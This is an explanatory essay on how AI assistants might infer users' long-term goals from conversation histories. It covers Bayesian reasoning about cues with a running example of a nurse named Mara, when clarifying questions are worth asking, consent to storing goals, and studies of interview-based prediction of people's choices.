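These figures are invented. Suppose that 2 per cent of 10,000 users like Mara, or 200 people, intend to go to law school, and that 60 per cent of them, or 120, ask the assistant about admissions. Suppose also that 3 per cent of the other 9,800 users, or 294, ask about admissions. Of the 414 users who ask, 120 intend to go, so if Mara has asked, the probability that she intends to go is 120/414, or about 29 per cent.

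The admissions question is twenty times as common among people who have the goal as among people who don't. This likelihood ratio measures the strength of the evidence. Even so, a nurse who asks the question probably doesn't have the goal, because so few nurses do. The result depends heavily on how common the goal is. If 10 per cent of users like Mara wanted to study law, the probability would be 69 per cent, and if half a per cent did, it would be 9 per cent.

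GUM's scoring prompt bases the score on the evidence for a goal, not on how common the goal is. High scores require explicit signs that the user is engaging with the material, and Mara's questions about admissions meet that standard. An assistant built this way could easily give an 8 to the inference that she wants to go to law school.

### Two cues from one application

Suppose Mara also asks about student loans, and that this is four times as common among people who intend to study law as among everyone else. If the two cues were independent, the assistant could multiply the 120 by four, giving 480 against the same 294. The probability that she intends to study law would rise to about 62 per cent, so law school would now look like the best explanation.

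But both questions came from her brother's application. To see what difference that makes, we can split the people who don't want to study law into those who are helping somebody else apply and those who aren't. The numbers are again invented, but they are consistent with the ones above.

| Out of 10,000 users | Want to study law | Helping someone apply | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 200 | 400 | 9,400 |
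| Asked about admissions | 120 | 240 | 54 |
| Asked about student loans | 80 | 160 | 820 |
| Asked about both | 48 | 96 | 5 |

Of the 149 people who asked about both admissions and loans, 48 (32 per cent) want to study law, barely a higher share than among everyone who asked about admissions. The loan question adds little because it separates people who are involved in an application from people who aren't, and the admissions question had mostly done that already. Applicants and their sisters ask about loans at the same rate, so the question doesn't help distinguish them. Ten more questions about essays, deadlines and interviews would have the same weakness, but one message containing the words "my brother" would be nearly conclusive evidence that the user is asking for someone else.

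GUM's revision step can make this mistake because it doesn't require the model to check whether two observations have a common cause. In the ice-cream example, it combined two scores of six into a ten. An assistant that never considers the middle column of the table will keep counting the brother's application as new evidence about Mara.

### Whether language models update this way

Without special training, smaller models are poor at this sort of reasoning even in simple settings. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) used a task in which an assistant recommends one of three flights and then learns which one the user preferred. Over five rounds, it has to work out how much the user cares about price, duration, stops and departure time. Gemma-2 9B, a small model from 2024, made the same recommendation as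 an ideal Bayesian assistant about a third of the time, no better than chance. After training on the ideal assistant's recommendations, it did so 84 per cent of the time.

A third version, trained on the users' true choices, reached only 69 per cent. The ideal assistant's recommendations are sometimes wrong, but they are the best guess from the evidence available at that point, and a model learns more about handling uncertainty from them than from the correct answers. Qiu (2025) introduced the method in *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* and reports that the skill carries over to new domains. Google Research's *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians* reports that models without this training often use a simple rule, such as assuming that everyone wants the cheapest option. The equivalent for goals would be to assume that every nurse wants promotion.

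Other tests have found different faults. *BayesBench* (2026) reports that smaller models adjust too little to new evidence, while larger ones can adjust too much when the evidence is skewed, as a chat history usually is. The larger models could often infer the type of viewer from anonymised film ratings, but did not reliably use this to predict the viewer's next ratings. *BED-LLM* (2025) warns against simply placing the whole history in the model's context, because the resulting beliefs are often inconsistent with what the user has said. In the games studied in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026), models' updating was roughly Bayesian at first but deteriorated as play went on.

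None of these experiments involved people's long-term goals, and the strongest current models may do better. A cautious developer could still have the model read the messages and list the goals that might explain them, then use ordinary code to calculate how likely each goal is. The code would need estimates of how common each goal is and how often people with that goal ask each question, which are hard to obtain.

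Changing goals are another problem, which better arithmetic wouldn't solve. The flight task assumes that the user's preferences stay the same, so the order of the evidence makes no difference to the ideal assistant. But people's higher-level goals can change over months, as Mitchell and colleagues argue, and most techniques for modelling users' preferences do not allow for this. For the half-marathon, order matters a great deal. Twenty messages about training mean something different if they come before six months of silence than if they come after.

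### What a history leaves out or disguises

People's conversations with assistants cover a biased sample of their lives. One ChatGPT user told Monteiro and colleagues that she used it mainly for work and that it didn't need to remember things about her family. A participant in the GUM study said that the emails in the account were "not representative of my life". Some of the errors in that study occurred because the system overemphasized what the inbox contained, such as one person's finances, a hobby or a recent purchase. Screenshots captured more of people's activity, but the participants who supplied them pointed out that GUM still missed what they did on their phones.

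Mara, a nurse, keeps a list of midwifery courses on her fridge but has never mentioned midwifery to the assistant. Her silence is weak evidence that she doesn't want to become a midwife. Suppose 3 per cent of nurses like her want to become midwives, and that 30 per cent of those would have asked the assistant about it by now, against 1 per cent of the rest. The absence of any such question lowers the probability that she wants to become one from 3 per cent to about 2. An assistant that treated the history as a full account of her life would lower it much further, and would be wrong because the history leaves out things like the list on her fridge.

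Like requests made for relatives, those made for an employer or out of curiosity have little to do with the user's own aims. *PreCoMem*, a 2026 paper on memory for dialogue systems, deliberately includes misleading material in its artificial test conversations. Its instructions call for chatter about other people that shares keywords with the fact in question, hypothetical remarks, and characters whose words a careless reader could attribute to the user. Real histories contain stranger material, such as a phishing email that GUM took, with fairly high confidence, to reflect its recipient's interests. If Mara pasted in her brother's personal statement for a grammar check, the assistant could mistake his lifelong wish to practise law for hers, because the statement is written in the first person.

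The remaining obstacles are supported by argument rather than measurement. How often a user raises a subject is a poor guide to how much it matters to them, because people ask about what is difficult, unfamiliar or tedious. Mara could send forty messages about a spreadsheet for the ward rota and none about the work she hopes to do for the rest of her life, and a system that counted topics would rank the spreadsheet first.

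One action can also serve several goals. If Mara is saving 200 euros a month, the money might be for a midwifery course, a later move to another city, or both. Since both can be true, evidence for one goal needn't count against the other, whereas evidence that the law-school questions were for her brother makes it less likely that they were for her.

People do many things out of habit or because they have no better option. A nurse who works nights for three years may prefer nights, or may have had no choice of shift. Her messages about sleeping in the daytime would look the same either way. To tell whether she chose the shifts, the assistant would need to know what other options she had, and chat histories rarely include that information.

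### Stronger and weaker evidence

Evidence of a goal is strong if people without that goal would rarely produce it. An assistant can use this test to roughly rank the evidence it finds in a user's conversation history.

| In the history | What it supports | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| One question on a subject | She needed an answer that day | A relative, her job, curiosity |
| Many questions on one subject | Some task is under way | One hard task, or somebody else's |
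| A pasted document or draft | She is working on this text | Another person wrote it or will use it |
| Repeated costly action, such as giving up evenings for a course | She is pursuing something | Duty, pressure, an employer's requirement |
| An explicit commitment, such as "I've accepted the place" | She intends to do it | A quotation, a hypothetical, a later change of mind |
| Plans that span several parts of life | She is arranging her life around it | A change that someone else has imposed |

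Actions that take time, money or effort are better evidence of a long-term goal than questions, which take almost no effort to ask. Many more people ask what a law degree involves than pay a deposit for one. Repetition strengthens the evidence when each occasion takes further effort. Five weekends of classes are stronger evidence than five questions in one evening, which may all have come from the same passing thought.

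Plans that span domains are also valuable because cues from separate parts of life have fewer causes in common, so multiplying their likelihood ratios introduces less error. Suppose Mara asked how to reduce her hours from September, what she could live on for three years, and which buses ran to the university in the evening. Her brother's application would explain none of these questions. If a request to plan reduced hours around a law course were forty times as common among people who intended to take the course as among everyone else who had asked about admissions and loans, such a request would raise the 32 per cent above to about 95 per cent.

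Even years of training like Agassi's don't prove that a person endorses a goal. An explicit statement is stronger evidence, provided that the words are the user's own and she meant them about herself.

### Needs inferred from long histories

Recent work has tried to use months of records to infer what people leave unsaid. For *Mem-PAL*, Huang, Dai and colleagues (2025) had a language model invent 100 users, each with about 29 sessions of device logs and conversations spread over nine months. In one test, a user makes a brief request and the assistant has to state the full need behind it, including two points that she hasn't mentioned but her background implies. GPT-4 graded the answers on how well they covered the unstated points.

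The assistant scored 17.5 when given only the request. Adding logs from the current session raised the score to 23.0, and retrieving whole past sessions raised it to 29.3. The researchers' own memory system, which stores recent situations and summaries of past conversations separately from general conclusions about the user, scored 32.5. Most of its benefit came from the summaries, since removing them cut the score to 28.0.

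Long histories therefore help an assistant infer what a user needs beyond the literal request. But the language model wrote each user's character and recurring needs first, then generated the conversations from them, so the histories were bound to reflect those needs. Real histories may not, as Mara's shows. The test also concerns what a person needs from a single request, such as a quick dinner that suits her diet. A system could be good at that without knowing anything about her goals for the next five years.

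Results from real people are less encouraging. In *Learning Next Action Predictors from Human-Computer Interaction*, Shaikh, Teutschbein and colleagues (2026) recorded about 1,800 hours of phone use by 20 volunteers over a month. Their model, LongNAP, predicts a person's next actions from their recent activity and from its notes on similar occasions. It beat ordinary prompted models by 39 per cent, but a language-model judge rated only 17 per cent of its predicted sequences as well aligned with what the person did. The figure rose to 26 per cent when the researchers kept only the most confident predictions.

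Predicting users' actions better would not necessarily make the model better at inferring their goals. The paper illustrates the task with a user who snoozes the alarm at 7:00, 7:01 and 7:02. A good model would predict another snooze and often be right, but the user's goal may well be to get up earlier.

### Keeping several explanations open

After two questions, the invented figures give a probability of about one third that Mara wants to go to law school herself and about two thirds that the application is somebody else's. An assistant that records only the more likely explanation will be wrong about one such user in three, while recording "wants to go to law school" would make it wrong about two in three. It would do better to store both explanations with their probabilities, along with the observations, and to leave some probability for explanations it hasn't listed.

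GUM only partly does this. It can hold a proposition that Mara is applying to law school and another that she is helping her brother, each with its own score. Revision may lower one score if the model notices that the propositions compete. But the scores don't have to add up to a fixed total, so both could stay at 7 out of 10. Simpler designs make doubt even harder to express. *Enabling Personalized Long-term Interactions in LLM-based Agents through Persistent Memory* (Westhäußer, Minker and Zepf, 2025) describes an assistant that starts with a profile of empty categories, which a language model fills in as the conversation goes on. An empty "goals" category encourages the model to enter something, so the model needs to be told explicitly that it can leave the category blank or write "asked about law-school admissions in March, unclear for whom".

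An assistant can reasonably keep several explanations open while they predict the same messages, and drop one when it can't account for something new. If Mara mentions her brother's interview date, the assistant can treat law school as very unlikely to be her own goal. Otherwise, it could ask her who is applying, but often it doesn't need to, because it can explain admissions tests equally well either way. It needs to know once it is about to do something that would suit only one of them, such as recommending law schools with evening classes near Mara's hospital.

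## When to ask, and how much

Before the assistant recommends law schools with evening classes near Mara's hospital, it could ask her who is applying. The question would interrupt her, take a few seconds to answer, and require her to reveal something about herself or her brother. A question is worth asking if the answer could change what the assistant does, and if the benefit of that change would outweigh these burdens.

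### What an answer is worth

Decision theorists call this worth the value of information. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, take the idea from work by Ronald Howard and others in the 1960s and apply it to AI assistants. In its simplest form:

value of information = expected payoff of the best choice after the answer − expected payoff of the best choice now

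Suppose, using invented values, that acting on the law-school goal is worth +10 if Mara really has it and −6 if she doesn't, and that doing nothing is worth 0. At the 29 per cent probability estimated from her admissions question, acting without asking is worth 0.29 × 10 − 0.71 × 6, or about −1.4, so the assistant does better to do nothing. If it asks and she answers truthfully, it will act only when the goal is real, so her answer is worth 0.29 × 10 = 2.9 on average, compared with 0 for doing nothing.

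| Probability that the goal is hers | Payoff of acting without asking | Best payoff without asking | Payoff with a truthful answer | Value of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29% | −1.4 | 0 (do nothing) | 2.9 | 2.9 |
| 62% | 3.9 | 3.9 (act) | 6.2 | 2.3 |
| 95% | 9.2 | 9.2 (act) | 9.5 | 0.3 |

If asking subtracts 1 from these payoffs, it is worthwhile anywhere between 10 and about 83 per cent, so the assistant should ask at 29 and 62 per cent but not at 95. The answer is most valuable at 37.5 per cent, where acting and doing nothing have the same expected payoff.

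The 62 per cent estimate was wrong because it counted her brother's application twice. The mistake does little harm here, since the assistant still asks. But if it found a third cue of the same strength in the same application, its estimate would rise to 87 per cent and the apparent value of asking would fall to 0.8. It would then recommend law schools to a woman who wants to be a midwife. Overconfidence is especially harmful here because it also keeps the assistant from asking the question that would have exposed the error.

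Even when an assistant is uncertain, asking is useful only if the answer could change its response, which isn't the case with Mara's questions about admissions tests. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues built an assistant, REVOIR, on this principle. A language model lists several things the user might mean, simulates the user's reply to a possible question, and estimates how much the reply would improve the final response. REVOIR asks only if the estimated improvement outweighs the burden of the exchange. On ambiguous factual questions, two versions that asked to reduce uncertainty were about as accurate, but they needed 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions when running on GPT-5.4-mini.

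In a second test, REVOIR planned household cooking tasks for users with hidden preferences, such as wanting non-dairy milk. Given examples of other users, it satisfied 56 to 59 per cent of the preferences, compared with 44 per cent for a model trained to ask questions, and it asked roughly a fifth as many questions as that model. However, language models simulated all the users, and real people may answer less helpfully.

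The severity of a mistake matters as much as its probability. If Mara can correct a bad recommendation by typing "it's for my brother", the penalty for the mistake might be 1 instead of 6. At 29 per cent, acting at once would then be worth 2.2 on average, and a truthful answer would add only 0.7, which is less than the penalty for asking. REVOIR also asked fewer questions when Nguyen-Hien and colleagues allowed simulated users to correct its responses, and it needed fewer clarifications in total, even counting the corrections. Relying on correction works for a recommendation on the screen, but Mara can't correct a goal that the assistant has silently saved to a profile she never sees.

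### What the calculation leaves out

The calculation assumes truthful answers, which a leading question may not get. If 30 per cent of people without the goal say yes anyway, the value of asking falls from 2.9 to 1.6 at the 29 per cent estimate. If 50 per cent do, it falls to 0.8 and the question is no longer worth asking.

The calculation also covers only goals that the assistant has already thought of. The assistant can use it to estimate the value of asking "Is the law-school application yours?", but not the value of an open question that might lead the user to mention midwifery. An assistant that asked only questions whose value it could estimate would keep checking its own guesses.

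Assigning every question the same burden of 1 is also unrealistic. Twenty questions worth 1.2 each would all pass the test, though hardly anyone would answer them all. The tenth question in a row is more of a burden than the first. A question about whether Mara wants children is more of a burden than one about who is applying to law school, even if both take five seconds, partly because answering it gives up more privacy.

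Clarifying questions may also make people less careful. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had 180 people use an assistant for everyday decisions such as choosing a flat. For half of them, the assistant asked two clarifying questions before making a recommendation. These participants felt better understood and were more satisfied, but they spent less time checking the recommendations and more often accepted them unchanged, including ones that broke a stated requirement. They were also more likely to accept an error if it involved a part of the decision the assistant had asked about.

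The questions also led to recommendations that fitted people's preferences better, so the experiment can't separate the effect of being asked from the effect of getting a more personal answer. For a goal profile, though, the combined effect is what matters. A user who has just described her ambitions for ten minutes may approve a wrong entry because the assistant seemed attentive. This extrapolates from choices about flats and earbuds, but it is a reason to ask for corrections again some days after an interview.

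### How tiring the questions are

Survey designers worry that a long questionnaire will make some people leave and others answer carelessly. People did leave the Leon trial's long questionnaire and the AI coaches that kept asking questions. In *Demonstrably Informed Consent in Privacy Policy Flows* (2026), a randomised experiment, people tended to find the process more burdensome when the software enforced more exposure to the policy and more retakes, though the association was modest.

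The best measurements of workload come from *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (Popowski, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a study in which 400 people described a social-media feed they would like to read. Everyone first wrote a description with minimal guidance. Half then talked to an AI interviewer, which asked about the feed's purpose, its topics and the qualities of a good post. The other half wrote a second description after reading a paragraph of advice on the same subjects (the "structured manual" condition). The study measured workload with the NASA Task Load Index, a standard questionnaire, on scales from 0 to 20.

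| | Interview | Structured manual |
|---|---|---|
| Mental demand and effort | No reliable difference | No reliable difference |
| Time pressure | 2.8 | 3.9 |
| Frustration | 3.4 | 4.0 |
| Feeling of success | 17.1 | 15.1 |
| Preferred the new feed to their first one | 48% | 33% |
| Preferred their first feed | 29% | 28% |

The interview took longer than writing a description, yet people felt less rushed and less frustrated. Some who wrote their own descriptions said they hadn't known what to put, while the main complaint about the interviewer was that it replied slowly. Time alone is therefore a poor measure of burden, since answering an easy question can be less tiring than writing something from scratch.

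Interviewed users also liked more of the posts in the resulting feed (56 per cent) than in the feed from their first description (50 per cent). The structured manual made no reliable difference. This looks more favourable to conversation than the Leon trial, in which a questionnaire did nearly as well as an AI coach. But Leon's questionnaire was a series of separate prompts, while the written alternative here was one text box with some advice above it, so an interview may have a clear advantage only over a weak form.

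All the workload scores were low, but Popowski and colleagues paid people $11 for a single session of about 40 minutes. The scores are weak evidence of how burdensome a question about ambitions would be for an unpaid user who opened an assistant to fix a spreadsheet.

### How many questions pay off

In simulations, asking a few questions helps less than one might expect. In *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning*, Bose, Li and colleagues (2026) tested a method called CAPE on preferences about how an assistant should explain things, such as whether to use humour or formal definitions. They scored responses from 0 (knowing nothing about the user's preferences) to 100 (knowing all of them). Responses that assumed average preferences, without asking any questions, scored between 72 and 82 in four subject areas. Asking five questions raised the scores to between 77 and 87,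 a gain of about four to six points in each area.

Five questions, each chosen based on earlier answers, worked about as well as six random ones. Most of CAPE's advantage came from knowing which preferences go together. For example, a user who rejects a conversational tone probably likes formal definitions, so one answer helps predict others. Life goals are probably harder to predict from one another. If we know that Mara wants to be a midwife, we still can't easily guess whether she also wants to learn Portuguese or move near the sea. These tests also used simulated users, and Bose and colleagues note that real users may be inconsistent or change their minds.

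Asking more questions may add little. On software tasks, *Asking What Matters* (2026) reports that success levelled off as the number of clarifying questions rose, while the proportion of answerable questions fell. Extra questions can also do harm, because people will answer even when they have no strong feelings, and Popowski and colleagues saw systems take such answers too seriously. Some participants found the feed based on their interview repetitive. The researchers had asked people to mark each preference as mild, ordinary or essential, which helps, and they recommend letting people say that they are "not sure". A goal interview needs the same option so that users don't make up goals to be polite.

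### Four times to ask

An assistant can ask about long-term goals in a long onboarding interview, in a few questions at the start, when a decision depends on the answer, or in periodic reviews.

| Timing | Whom it suits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Long onboarding interview | People who have come for help with something large, such as a change of career | They pay the whole cost before they have seen any benefit |
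| One to three questions at the start | New users who expect to come back | A goal may not come to mind that day |
| A question when a decision depends on it | Occasional users, and people who dislike interviews | It misses goals that no conversation touches |
| Periodic review | Long-standing users with saved goals | It becomes a chore if nothing has changed |

Questions are easiest to justify at the point of decision, because the assistant knows what the answer is for and the user can see why it is asking. If, just before recommending evening classes, the assistant had asked Mara who was applying, that single question would have avoided attributing a false goal to her, though the assistant still would not have learned about midwifery.

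An early question is more speculative, but a long-term goal affects many later decisions. At 95 per cent confidence, the answer about law school was worth only 0.3 for one recommendation. If the assistant expected to make ten similar recommendations over the year, with no chance for Mara to correct it in between, the answer would be worth about 3, enough to justify asking. REVOIR can't count this benefit because it looks only one step ahead, a limitation its designers acknowledge. This matters more for goals that last years than for a single omelette.

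A long interview is harder to defend as a default. Leon's conversations took about 22 minutes to set goals for one month, which is reasonable for career coaching but too long for someone who wants a recipe. Offering the interview as an option would show which users want it.

A general-purpose assistant should probably ask one open question early on, such as "Is there anything you're working towards that I should know about?", and ask more when a decision depends on the answers. The evidence above comes from single sessions and simulated users, so this recommendation rests mostly on argument. Once the profile holds goals that could go out of date, it makes sense to review them with the user. Once a year would often be enough, with an earlier question if something seems to have changed. For example, if Mara sent twenty messages about training for her half-marathon and then didn't mention it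 for six months, the assistant should ask one short question about it the next time she asks about exercise.

### Whether models ask without being told

Language models have tended to ask too few questions. *Do You Even Know What I Want?* (Sikes and Sreedharan, 2026) tested whether models would ask about a user's unstated goals in planning problems, such as stacking blocks or delivering packages. A simulated person had two to six goals, and the model saw only some of them, along with the plan the person expected a robot to follow. Four openly available models had to work out the full list of goals, and none of them asked a question.

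The prompts partly explain this, because they required a final answer in a set format, which left no room for a question. When the researchers told three of the models to ask, and had another language model reply as the person, the results were mixed. With one prompt, Gemma went from 13 to 42 per cent of block-stacking problems fully correct, but Qwen fell from 52 to 37 per cent on problems about planetary rovers. The models also added false goals to more of their answers after asking, with Qwen's share rising from 11 to 36 per cent. The simulated person sometimes gave misleading replies, which may account for some of this.

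Models also rarely ask for missing information when tested on requests adapted from real ones. Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely*, examined 5,000 requests to a commercial assistant and found that more than half lacked critical information. They then removed details from real requests to test whether models would ask questions. Seven models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, asked a question on fewer than 11 per cent of the incomplete versions. Larger models were not consistently better.

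Telling a model to ask more questions can make it ask when it doesn't need to. Given that instruction, Qwen3.5-27B asked for clarification on about 38 to 47 per cent of vague requests and about 43 per cent of complete ones, so it hardly distinguished between them. After Zhang and colleagues trained it on which questions recovered missing information, it asked for clarification on about 88 to 91 per cent of vague requests and only 5 per cent of complete ones. The simulated user in this test always cooperated, which makes asking look better than it would with real people.

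These results concern missing details of a task. A model that asks about the budget for a laptop may still never ask what its user wants from the next five years. Some products now ask questions before they start a long piece of work, but developers shouldn't rely on the model to ask about long-term goals. They should build that question into the product, along with a limit on how often the assistant repeats it.

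### Skipping a question

Users should be able to skip any question about their goals without giving a reason. Zhang and colleagues recommend a clear option to decline, because an assistant trained to seek information could press people for more than the task needs. If a user skips a question about their plans, the assistant can give less tailored advice, but it should not withhold help or ask again in the next conversation. "Not now" and "don't ask me about this" should be separate choices, since a user in a hurry may be happy to answer next week.

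A user who doesn't object to having a goal stored hasn't necessarily consented to it. If the assistant writes "I'll remember that you want to study law unless you object" and Mara carries on with her question about admissions tests, she may have agreed, missed the sentence or decided not to argue. The transcript would look the same in all three cases. If silence counted as a yes, the people who read least carefully would be recorded as agreeing most often.

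An assistant that relied on the payoff calculation would go ahead even if she didn't answer its question, because at 62 per cent, acting was worth 3.9 without an answer. That may be acceptable for a suggestion she can ignore. But whatever its estimate, the assistant should need an explicit yes before saving a goal or doing something on her behalf that she can't easily undo.

A user who says nothing about her goals may still have some. She may be tired, undecided, unwilling to tell a company about her plans, or there for something else. A profile therefore needs to distinguish between "not asked", "asked and skipped" and "said she has no particular goal at the moment". Only the last is definite information about her goals, and even that may change.

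When a user skips a question, that should also limit what the assistant infers. If Mara declines to say whether she wants children and the assistant then searches her old messages for the answer, it has ignored her refusal.

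## Testing whether the learned goals are accurate

Mara could answer every question the assistant asks, and its profile of her could still be partly wrong. To find out how much of it is right, a developer would ideally compare it with her endorsed goals. No test measures those goals directly, but five other comparisons each capture part of the concept.

| Yardstick | What a good result shows | What it leaves open |
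|---|---|---|
| She endorses the entry | She recognises the goal as hers today | Whether she agreed out of politeness, and what the profile has missed |
| The entry matches what she says weeks later | The goal was more than a passing mood | Whether the assistant put the idea in her head |
| The profile predicts her choices | It contains something that bears on what she does | Whether she approves of what she does |
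| She makes progress | She is putting in effort, or the goal is easy | Whether the goal is her own |
| She doesn't regret the goal later | It still seems worthwhile now that she knows what it involved | Whether another goal would have suited her better |

Asking users whether they endorse each recorded goal is the easiest test and the closest to the definition, but people readily accept vague or flattering entries. Asking Mara to list her goals again a few weeks later, without showing her the profile, reduces that problem. However, a goal missing from her second list may be one she has dropped, forgot to mention or never had. If the gap is only two weeks, she is unlikely to have dropped it, since few five-year goals change that fast.

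Choices depend on circumstances as well as goals, so a profile can predict a choice correctly and still be wrong about the goal. If Mara wants to be a midwife but takes the ward manager's job because her rent goes up, a profile that recorded management as her ambition will have predicted her choice better than one that recorded midwifery. Progress is also an imperfect test, because people make progress on goals that others chose for them. It is hard to measure, and the Leon trial relied on people's ratings of their own progress.

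Regret takes years to appear and depends partly on luck. Someone who fails a midwifery course may regret having started, even though she really wanted to be a midwife. Others come to accept whatever they ended up doing, which would hide the assistant's mistakes. None of the interview experiments described here followed people for more than about two weeks, so they provide no evidence on regret.

A score on any of these measures is hard to interpret without a baseline. A retest benchmark, which is how well a person's earlier answers match her later ones, also helps.

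### What a one-hour interview predicted

Su and colleagues tested whether an AI interview helps a model predict people's choices, and their results depended heavily on the baseline. Forty-six adults typed answers to ten open questions on themes such as fears, relationships and value conflicts. The AI interviewer then asked three to five follow-up questions based on their answers and wrote a summary of each person. The process took about an hour.

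Afterwards, the participants answered 25 dilemmas with no correct answer, such as how to respond to a friend who keeps cancelling plans. Most of the dilemmas had three or four options. OpenAI's GPT-5 then tried to predict each person's choices using different parts of their interview.

| Information used for the prediction | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full transcript | 0.400 |
| Ten core questions and answers only | 0.395 |
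| The interviewer's summary | 0.388 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.392 |
| No model, just the other participants' most common answer | 0.407 |

None of the differences is statistically significant. With 46 people, the study could have missed a small benefit, but its confidence interval rules out the full transcript improving on no information by more than about four percentage points. A second predictor, DeepSeek-V4 Pro, scored 0.357 with the full transcript, significantly worse than always predicting the most common answer.

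The adaptive follow-up questions did no better than four fixed ones. Among the 26 participants who answered both kinds, accuracy was 0.402 with the adaptive questions and 0.394 with the fixed ones, a difference well within chance. The comparison is imperfect because the fixed questions drew slightly shorter answers and came after the dilemmas.

Su and colleagues then had another model, Claude Opus 5.5, examine the 453 wrong predictions on the multiple-choice dilemmas to find out why they were wrong. For 85 per cent of them, it found nothing in the transcript that distinguished the person's choice from the other options. In the rest, it found that GPT-5 had overlooked useful evidence (4 per cent of all errors), failed to combine evidence from different answers (4 per cent) or drawn the wrong conclusion from a relevant passage (7 per cent).

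An auditor that knows the right answer may judge the evidence with hindsight, so the researchers ran a second audit without showing the model any answers or predictions. It found relevant evidence for 52 per cent of the 782 combinations of person and dilemma, but most of that evidence was weak. Only nine combinations had an explicit statement about the kind of situation in the dilemma. Where there was evidence, the option it favoured was the person's real choice 35 per cent of the time, which is worse than the 48 per cent from choosing the most common answer. An auditor from a different model family reached similar conclusions, though no human checked either set of labels.

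In the few cases where GPT-5 misinterpreted good evidence, it tended to predict that people would follow rules, keep the peace and meet every obligation, when they had chosen something more pragmatic. A model with the same tendency might too readily infer that Mara wants the ward manager's job because she feels she ought to.

The transcripts did contain information about personality. The researchers asked GPT-5 for two guesses at each person's type on the Myers–Briggs questionnaire, a popular test that sorts people into 16 types. One of the guesses matched the self-reported type for 33 per cent of participants when GPT-5 had only the ten core answers, and for 54 per cent when it also had the adaptive follow-ups. This is weak evidence, because the same follow-ups barely improved predictions of the Big Five traits, which psychologists use more often. The researchers conclude that such interviews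 "elicit traits, not decision policies".

### From dilemmas to goals

The result applies only partly to long-term goals. Few people have a ready-made policy for the dilemmas, but many have thought about their goals for years and can state them when asked. Mara has wanted to be a midwife for two years, so one open question may be enough for her to say so. The interviewer's ten themes did not include the person's plans for the next few years, so the study provides little evidence about interviews that ask for goals directly.

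This result is more relevant to an assistant that infers a goal from a person's general character. If the assistant learned that Mara cares about seeing things through, it still wouldn't know whether she wants to be a midwife, a teacher or a better nurse, just as general values did not settle the dilemmas. Even if it has recorded her goal correctly, it doesn't know what she would sacrifice for it, so it should ask her if she must choose between a course in another city and living near her brother.

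Su and colleagues suggest asking about past behaviour in situations that closely resemble the decisions to be predicted. This suggestion is sensible but has not been tested. Their own fixed questions partly did this, for example by asking about a time when money or other people's expectations forced a compromise, but did not improve accuracy.

Follow-up questions may still be useful for discovering goals. For *AI-Moderated Interviews for Market Research and Digital Twins Calibration*, Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026) interviewed 293 homeowners about windows and doors, randomly assigning each to an adaptive AI interviewer or to fixed questions with no follow-ups. The adaptive interviews uncovered more customer needs for the same budget. The researchers then used each transcript to predict that person's reactions to advertisements and other marketing material. Both kinds of transcript led to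 better predictions than demographic information alone, but the adaptive ones had no advantage over the fixed ones.

Learning someone's goals is more like discovering their needs than predicting their reaction to an advertisement. This gives some reason to keep follow-up questions in a goal interview, although people's needs for a window are much simpler than their goals for the next five years.

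There is almost no evidence on whether months of ordinary conversation would do better than an interview. A researcher on the dilemma study asked an assistant with months of memory to predict their answers. It got 39 per cent right, compared with 63 per cent for GPT-5 with the interview transcript and 50 per cent for GPT-5 with no information. The comparison is only anecdotal because it involved one person and the assistant had already been exposed to the study materials.

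### Why two-hour interviews did better

*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) reports a much more favourable result. An AI voice interviewer talked to each of 1,052 American adults for roughly two hours about their life stories and their views on society. The participants then filled in the General Social Survey, a long-running American questionnaire on subjects such as religion, politics, family and work, and answered it again two weeks later. In the latest version of the paper, Claude Opus 5.5 predicts each person's first set of answers.

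| Method | Accuracy on the survey |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35.0% |
| Most common answer | 59.3% |
| Model given demographic information | 60.4% |
| Model given the interview | 69.4% |
| Model given the interview and the person's other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

Other researchers often cite an earlier version of this result as a ratio. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026), for example, gives it as 85 per cent of participants' own consistency. On the current figures, the ratio is 69.4/79.5, or 87 per cent. That sounds almost as good as asking the person again, but giving everyone the most common answer would score 59.3/79.5, or 75 per cent, without any interview. It is more informative to calculate how much of the distance between the baseline and the retest the interview covers:

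(69.4 − 59.3) / (79.5 − 59.3) = 10.1 / 20.2 = 50%

By this measure, the interview gets the model about halfway from knowing nothing about a person to matching her own consistency. That is a real achievement, but a much smaller one than readers might assume from the 87 per cent figure.

A model's accuracy can exceed the retest figure, even though researchers often call that figure a ceiling. Suppose someone answers yes to a question 70 per cent of the time, depending on her mood. Two of her answers will agree 58 per cent of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3), while a model that always guesses yes will be right 70 per cent of the time. The retest still shows roughly how much of the error comes from people's own inconsistency.

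Both studies can be right because they test predictions of different things. Park and colleagues report that the interviews contain the answer to about one survey question in ten and a basis for inferring it for about four in ten. For instance, if someone mentions that she is a full-time student, the model can infer that she probably has no supervisor at work. In the dilemma study, only about one combination in a hundred had an explicit statement on which to base a prediction.

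Deng and colleagues point out that the two-hour interviews cover many of the same areas of life as the survey, which may account for some of the interviews' success. Park and colleagues removed 27 survey questions that closely resembled interview questions, so simple repetition is not the explanation, but the remaining overlap in topics still made the interviews well suited to the test.

The studies agree where their tests are most similar. Park's participants also played five economic games, in which they decided how to share or invest real money. On a scale from 0 to 1, predictions based on the interview were off by 0.28 on average, the same error as predicting the average choice for everyone. Participants' own choices two weeks later differed from their original ones by 0.21. The interviews therefore improved predictions of attitudes but not of these choices.

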